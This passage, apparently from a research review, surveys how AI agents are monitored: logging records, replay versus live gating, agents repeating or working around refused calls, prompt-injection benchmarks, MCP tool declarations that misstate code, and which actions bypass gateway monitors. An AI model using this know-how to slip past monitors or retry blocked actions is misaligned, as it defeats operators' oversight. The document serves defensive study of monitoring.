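They propose a standard twelve-field record for each event. Besides the tool, action, object and recipient, it would include the time, who acted, where the data came from, how much to trust that source, and identifiers for the session and any approval. It would also describe the state before and after the action. Software that runs a benchmark already has this information when it carries out a call, so saving it would take little extra work.

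A field for approvals helps only if the user has a chance to approve something. Each AgentDojo run contains exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user can't respond to anything the agent proposes. STAC's conversations average 2.6 user messages. A strict search found language granting permission in 39 of the 483 conversations, and it came before the harmful step in only three of those.

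By contrast, approvals are common in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around conversation. Agents serve customers of a shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. Written policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes an order or booking. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded conversations, which averaged about seven customer messages each. In 52.5% of them, the customer explicitly gave permission before the change.

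The agent changed something in 88.7% of the conversations, so an approval rule would often apply, but it could raise many alarms. About four in ten of the conversations with a change had no recognisable permission beforehand. In those cases, either the agent broke the policy or the search missed the customer's words. τ-bench's score does not show which, because it does not check whether the agent asked for confirmation. The benchmark also contains no labelled attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on it. They recommend building a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

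Missing information can also undermine the monitoring of live agents. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. In some of them, checks ran before the agent changed the database. Without the checks, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding the checks did not significantly reduce that rate. In the conversations that Im traced, the checks rejected valid requests because the summary of evidence they were given omitted details such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

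### What replay cannot show

If a monitor ends the run at its first alarm, a recording is enough to show what the monitor would have done, because the monitor changes nothing before that point. *SafeMCP* (2026) uses this argument to justify using recorded runs to score monitors that only stop an agent. But many agent monitors refuse a call and let the agent continue, and a recording made without the monitor does not show how the agent would respond to a refusal. Ray shows that such recordings may not reveal how well a monitor will balance safety against blocked work once its refusals affect later calls.

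Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured how much this matters. They recorded 7,200 runs of a coding agent without a gate, then considered two gates that refuse risky calls and let the agent try again. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent does something harmful:

| Source of the estimate | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range consistent with the recordings | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
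| Treating each refusal as the end of the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Restarting the agent from just before each refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs with the gate | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Treating a refusal as the end of the run made both gates look safer than they were, because agents sometimes did harm after being refused. Restarting the agent from a saved state gave results close to those of a full live test, with far fewer new calls. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its instructions, and it gave up on tasks more often than predicted from the recordings. Even announcing a monitor can therefore make old recordings misleading.

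Live tests give some idea of what agents do after a refusal. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) enforced rules about earlier events on five models working through τ²-bench. The monitor stopped 338 changes that customers had not confirmed. Agents often repeated a refused call; one small model made 271 blocked attempts at only 141 different actions. Agents met the missing requirement and then completed 5.5% of refused actions when the monitor gave no explanation, and 9.1% when it told them which rule they had broken.

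The monitor reduced task completion less than one might expect from the low recovery rates. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor, 68.9% with unexplained refusals and 70.9% with explained ones. One reason may be that some of the refused calls were mistakes that the task did not need.

Enforcement can improve an agent's results. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked each call as the model wrote it and had the model generate another if the call broke a rule. On τ-bench, the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. So the 29.3% false positive rate in the AgentDojo replay does not mean that users would lose 29.3% of their tasks. Kekatos and colleagues call it a proxy for the effect on users' tasks, since they never reran the blocked ones.

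The recordings also come from models that companies have since replaced, and newer models follow AgentDojo's standard injections much less often. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own attack succeeded in 10.4% of cases against Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% against Haiku 5.5. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), single attack attempts with fixed goals succeeded less than 1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. When the attacker's goal was instead a wrong result close to the user's own task, attacks succeeded between 3.4% and 13.7% of the time.

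This change in which attacks succeed could matter more for monitoring than the lower overall rate. If a user asks for a payment and the attack only changes the amount, a rule about types of action will treat the attacked and harmless runs the same. A payee check would not help either if the money still goes to a known account. The detection rate on GPT-4o's recordings may therefore overstate how well these rules would detect the attacks that still work on newer models, though nobody has replayed those attacks through them.

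Replay is also a poor guide to how an agent will behave after its model is changed. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 recorded runs, and it reproduced none of them in full, whereas the original model reproduced all 99 when given the same inputs and random seeds.

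## Monitors and tool declarations in deployed systems

Experiments leave out much of what determines whether people keep using a monitor, such as the work of maintaining it and the disruption its errors cause. Host monitors have been in daily use for longer than agent monitors. On Linux, simple kernel-enforced limits have become standard, but learned profiles of system calls have not.

### What lasted on Unix and Linux

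Sana Security sold Primary Response, a commercial version of the sequence method, to protect servers. Unlike the prototype pH, which delayed anomalous calls, it blocked them, but only if they manipulated files. Forrest and colleagues explain that most programs cope better with a failed file operation than with other failed calls, so a mistaken block did less damage. The product also learned which arguments were normal for file calls. This was meant to reduce false alarms further and to stop attacks that change a call's arguments but not the order of calls. Forrest and colleagues report no detection or false alarm rates for the product.

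Linux meanwhile gained simpler mechanisms that enforce lists of permissions. With seccomp (short for "secure computing"), a program or the software that starts it gives the kernel a filter. The kernel applies the filter to every system call and can allow the call, refuse it or end the process. The filter can check which call the program is making and the raw values of the call's arguments, but it cannot read text stored elsewhere in memory, such as a file's path. A filter could therefore stop `lpr` from starting another program, but could not restrict `lpr` to certain files.

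AppArmor can do that, because its profile for each program lists the paths it may read or write. SELinux labels every process and file and allows access only where a rule permits that combination of labels. All three mechanisms mostly check each request on its own, so they are near the bottom of Shu and colleagues' ranking. An AppArmor profile could express much of Ko's specification for `rdist`, but not the condition that detected the attack, because that depends on which files the program has already created during that run.

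These mechanisms are now common in deployed systems. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, applies a seccomp filter by default. Ubuntu ships with AppArmor enabled, and Android and Red Hat's Linux enforce SELinux policies. Judged by adoption, simple allowlists outlasted rich profiles of normal behaviour. One likely reason is that no analyst has to review a refused call. Another is that whoever ships the program can write the policy once and test it, so many false alarms are found as bugs before release.

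Adoption is weak evidence of security, though. A default filter has to be loose enough for nearly every program, so it may also allow much of what an attacker needs. The allowlists also come free with the operating system, while Primary Response was one company's product, so its commercial fate is little evidence of how well it detected attacks.

Behavioural detection is also still in use. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, name Falco and Tetragon as current tools that record process activity across a whole machine. The production servers in Uetz and colleagues' study also had a rule-based monitor of system calls. Google now offers a similar service for the machines that run agents. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, it looks for malicious programs, container escapes and reverse shells (connections that give an outsider a command line). These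 tools are closer to misuse detection than to the profiles of Forrest and colleagues.

### What developers declare about their tools

An allowlist for an agent requires a description of what each tool does, and the most readily available one is the tool's own declaration. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, measured how developers use MCP's four behaviour hints. They requested a list of tools from all 9,234 servers with a remote address in the official MCP registry as of 27 July 2026, without calling any of the tools. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

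At least one hint appears on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher supplies 45.0% of all the tools and sets all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. A smaller survey, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). It also classified just 7.00% of the descriptions as giving any security guidance. The figures vary too much between samples for any of them to represent MCP tools in general.

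The hint about destructive changes matters most to a monitor but is the least informative. Developers set it on 65.8% of the tools in the census, but it has no meaning for a tool also declared read-only. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructive hint that applies, and 3.1% are declared possibly destructive. A client that followed the protocol's cautious defaults would also have to treat the 26.0% of tools without any hints as possibly destructive. If it asked the user to confirm each call to such a tool, many of the prompts would probably concern harmless tools, and users may stop reading them.

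Even a hint from a trusted server has no effect unless some software acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examines whether the server or the agent's software asks the user before a destructive tool runs. Its coding guide has a separate category for tools that try to ask but go ahead anyway if the client cannot show the question. It lists approval as something the developer has to switch on in two developer kits, LangChain's MCP adapters and mcp-use.

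Even complete and accurate hints would not give a monitor all the information it needs. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that pays an invoice but never receives the confirmation. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. The trace would contain one call with an unknown outcome and one successful call, whether or not the first payment went through. A hint can mark a call as safe to repeat, but the hints have no field for a payment identifier that would let the server recognise the repeat, or for a way to check whether the first payment went through.

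### Whether the declarations are true

The census covers only what developers declare. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares declarations with code. The researchers, a different group from the developers of Progent, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Their software, DCIChecker, extracts each tool's name, schema and description, and gathers the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep.

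A language model then compares the description with the code. One prompt asks whether they are consistent, and another asks whether they are inconsistent. If the answers disagree, a further prompt weighs the reasons given for each. Asking both ways matters because the wording strongly affected the result. On 400 tools checked by hand, the first prompt alone found 47% of the real inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about one in five of its alarms was false.

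DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools collected and 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a usable description and code. Of the servers, 775 (35.0%) had at least one flagged tool. The most common fault, in 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. Such a description can make an agent choose the wrong tool, but it doesn't necessarily hide harmful behavior. Another flagged tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

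Undeclared side effects are a bigger concern for monitoring. They include changing files, using large amounts of computing power and sending data to outsiders. They were the main fault in 24.8% of the flagged tools, or about 2.8% of the tools checked. Many may be harmless. For example, a weather tool might store the user's city to improve later recommendations. But a monitor that relies on the tool's description would treat the call as a simple lookup.

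The true share of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat higher than 11.20%. A manual check of 400 tools found 8 mistakes among the 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 5 among the 200 it had not. DCIChecker therefore found 97% of the inconsistencies in that sample, but it had flagged half of the sample and only about one in nine tools in the full collection. If the same error rates hold for all 17,030 tools, about 1,830 of the flagged tools are really inconsistent and DCIChecker missed about 380 others. The total would then be about 13%, and DCIChecker would have found about 83% of the inconsistent tools. Five mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, but a balanced test sample can overstate the share of inconsistencies a detector finds, even when its alarms are nearly always right.

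Neither the census nor this study compared the four behaviour hints with the code, so they don't show what share of tools have a false "read-only" label. The share of faulty tools also differs from the share of faulty calls. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the sample but contained 60.3% of the cases, so an operator who avoids those servers would encounter far fewer cases.

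A declaration can also become false after the user approves the tool. MCP lets a server notify clients that its list of tools has changed, but a dishonest server can omit the notification. A client can check by storing a fingerprint of the approved declaration and comparing it with the fingerprint of each new one. This catches every change in the text, including spelling corrections, so somebody has to decide which changes need new approval.

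Comparing declarations does not reveal a change in a tool's code if its description stays the same. If the tool runs on the user's own machine, the operator can install one fixed version and check that its files don't change. The client never receives a remote tool's code, so it would need either proof from the server of which code is running or evidence of what the tool does.

### Where the monitor sits

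A monitor can check only the actions it observes. Many companies place a gateway between an agent and its tools, which checks every request sent through it. But the software around the model can also act on the machine it runs on without going through the gateway. Schneider's theory assumes that the monitor has a complete record, and whether it does depends on where the operator installs it.

Where a monitor runs also determines what information it receives about a tool call. Suppose an agent uses a tool called `read_file` to open `/data/r.txt`. A gateway that handles the request receives the tool's name, the path and any other arguments. A monitor in the kernel receives a record of the system call that opens `/data/r.txt`, which identifies the process that made the call and its parent process. The record does not show which tool the agent called, or in which session. The kernel monitor also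 receives events from unrelated programs on the same machine.

Toyoda and colleagues worked out this trade-off for 15 kinds of route by which a model's decision can take effect. Their analysis gives the following picture:

| Place of the monitor | What it can inspect | Routes it should check, of 15 | Unrelated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | Full requests, with arguments | 1 | Few |
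| Gateway for remote and local tools | Full requests, with arguments | 3 | Few |
| Permission system in the agent's own software | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 | Few |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 | Many |

The counts give every route equal weight, although an agent may use one route for nearly everything. A gateway that checks only the remote-tool route could cover an agent well if the agent does all its work through remote tools. The researchers also used judgement to draw up the list of routes, in discussion with two AI models, and other people might divide the routes differently.

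To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, which installs a real monitor and runs a fixed script of 15 individual actions (not the 15 routes). The script drives real agent software without a language model, so every run is the same. Before each run, guardscope attempts a forbidden action and continues only if the monitor refuses it, because a monitor that had not finished starting up would seem to miss everything. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened. Guardscope compares this record with the monitor's and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something other than the policy, such as a block on outgoing connections.

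A gateway and the agent software's own permission system together checked seven of the 15 actions, and the other eight took effect unchecked. The kernel-level monitor, ActPlane, checked seven of those eight, allowing six and denying one, so a deployment with both setups might have checked 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining monitors at different layers, although they did not run this particular combination.

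The researchers say that the runs confirmed their analysis, but the kernel result confirms it only as an upper limit. The analysis found that a kernel monitor could check every kind of action in the script. ActPlane missed more than half of the actions because a kernel monitor examines only the operations its developers chose to intercept. It was also harder to install. It failed to load on two of the Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried, so they ran it on another.

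The study's main limitation is that the script exercised only four of the 15 routes. The results for the other 11 come from reasoning about the designs. The counts of seven and eight also depend on which actions the researchers put in the script, so they can't be used to estimate the share of an agent's real activity that a monitor would miss. "Checked" means only that an action reached the monitor, which could still have allowed every harmful action if its policy was badly written. Toyoda and colleagues did not measure detection rates or false alarms, and they note that one successful denial is weak evidence of how well a monitor enforces its policy.

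### Deciding on what a tool actually does

If descriptions can be wrong and a gateway receives only the request, a monitor could instead base its decision on the tool's effects. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) proposes a way to do this. It gives the example of a tool described as writing text to a file. The tool does so, but also sends its own name and the size of the text to a module that collects usage statistics. Even that might be an unacceptable leak for a company with secret source code.

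The proposal has four parts:

- A program analyses the tool's code without running it and produces a summary of its possible effects, such as writing files or contacting the network.
- The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each operation that has an effect. The analysis checks that no such operation lacks one.
- Software on the user's side compares the summary with the user's policy before each call. If it allows the call, it also sends limits for the sandboxes to enforce.
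- The server proves that it is running the same code that the program analysed, a technique called remote attestation.

The analysis needs the sandboxes because it has to cover every possible run, as do Wagner and Dean's models of Unix programs. The tool in the example takes the file's path as an argument, so it could write anywhere. Without a sandbox, a policy that permits writing only in the project folder would have to reject the tool even for legitimate uses. With a sandbox, the user's software can allow the call and send the permitted folder with it. The sandbox then checks the actual path just before the tool writes.

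Remote attestation would also reveal when a tool's code had changed but its description had not, since the new code would no longer match the summary. This makes the proposal stronger than comparing declarations, but it requires much more work from developers, who would have to add the sandboxes, run the analysis and supply the proof. A user could not apply the method to a remote tool whose developer refused. Somebody also has to label the effects of common library functions so that the analysis can recognise them.

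Adam and colleagues tried a prototype on one real MCP server written by others. It correctly verified where the server used sandboxes and found effects that were not sandboxed. They call the experiments preliminary, and one server is too few to show how often the analysis would reject harmless tools. They assume that the user's policy already exists and is correct, and they exclude attackers who tamper with the server's machine or operating system.

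Knowing a tool's effects does not establish the purpose of using it. In another example, which Adam and colleagues observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so the two ordinary requests together reveal it, even though both tools worked as described. To prevent the leak, a policy would have to forbid publishing that file, and a person or program would have to recognise the key as secret.

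### Google's monitors for agents

Google is one of the large operators now selling behavioural monitoring for agents. Its Agent Anomaly Detection service entered private preview in September 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* says the service reads an agent's logs, including prompts, responses and tool calls, and reports sessions in which the agent seems to have gone outside its intended boundaries. The categories of anomaly are tool misuse, privilege abuse, failures that spread between agents, agents abandoning their assigned role, and excessive resource use.

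The service works in three layers. Fast statistical detectors and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A second, more thorough layer reasons about those sessions and explains its verdict. The last layer examines individual tool calls and their arguments. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reports that a language model does the reasoning in the second layer, and describes an agent that manages an inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its `list_inventory` tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual.

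This arrangement saves money because the language model reads only part of the traffic. It also means that a harmful session which looks statistically normal never reaches the model. If the first layer passed on 80% of harmful sessions and the model recognised 90% of those, the service would detect 72% overall, however good the explanations were. (Both rates are invented for illustration.)

The analysis runs separately from the agent's work, so it does not slow the agent down, but it cannot stop a harmful call before it takes effect. It resembles the host intrusion detectors of the 1990s in this respect. An operator must switch it on for each agent, and the agent must run on Google's platform, use its Python development kit and keep suitable logs in the United States. Agents that fail these conditions do not appear in the list of monitored agents, so an operator needs a separate inventory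 to identify the unmonitored ones.

So far the service relies on Google's detectors, with no specification from the customer beyond the agent's instructions. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says customers will be able to add their own, written partly in ordinary language and partly as fixed rules. A separate product already checks calls before they run. It uses a language model to compare each proposed call with the user's request and the company's written rules, and a call has to pass both tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*).

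In Google's example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased results only to addresses inside the company. The monitor allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an investor. When a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, the monitor blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. Google warns that the model's verdicts may vary and advises customers to review them in a trial mode before letting the monitor block anything.

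### Rates from the field

Google's overview gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for Agent Anomaly Detection. Each finding has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. A score of 0.9 would be very useful if nine in ten such findings were true anomalies, but operators have to verify this on their own sessions. A true anomaly may also not be an attack, as the inventory example shows.

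Google Cloud (2026) added a display of how many calls the monitor allows and denies under the policies that block calls. These counts help an operator notice a sudden change, but they do not separate correct denials from mistaken ones or show which allowed calls were harmful.

Anthropic's published rates for Claude Code's auto mode are closer to what an operator needs, because they come from real use. However, staff of an AI company may use agents differently from customers, and the detection rate covers only dangerous actions that somebody had already found. To estimate how many others the monitor missed, an operator would have to inspect a random sample of sessions without alarms. If one in 1,000 of those sessions were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would be expected to contain only one harmful session.
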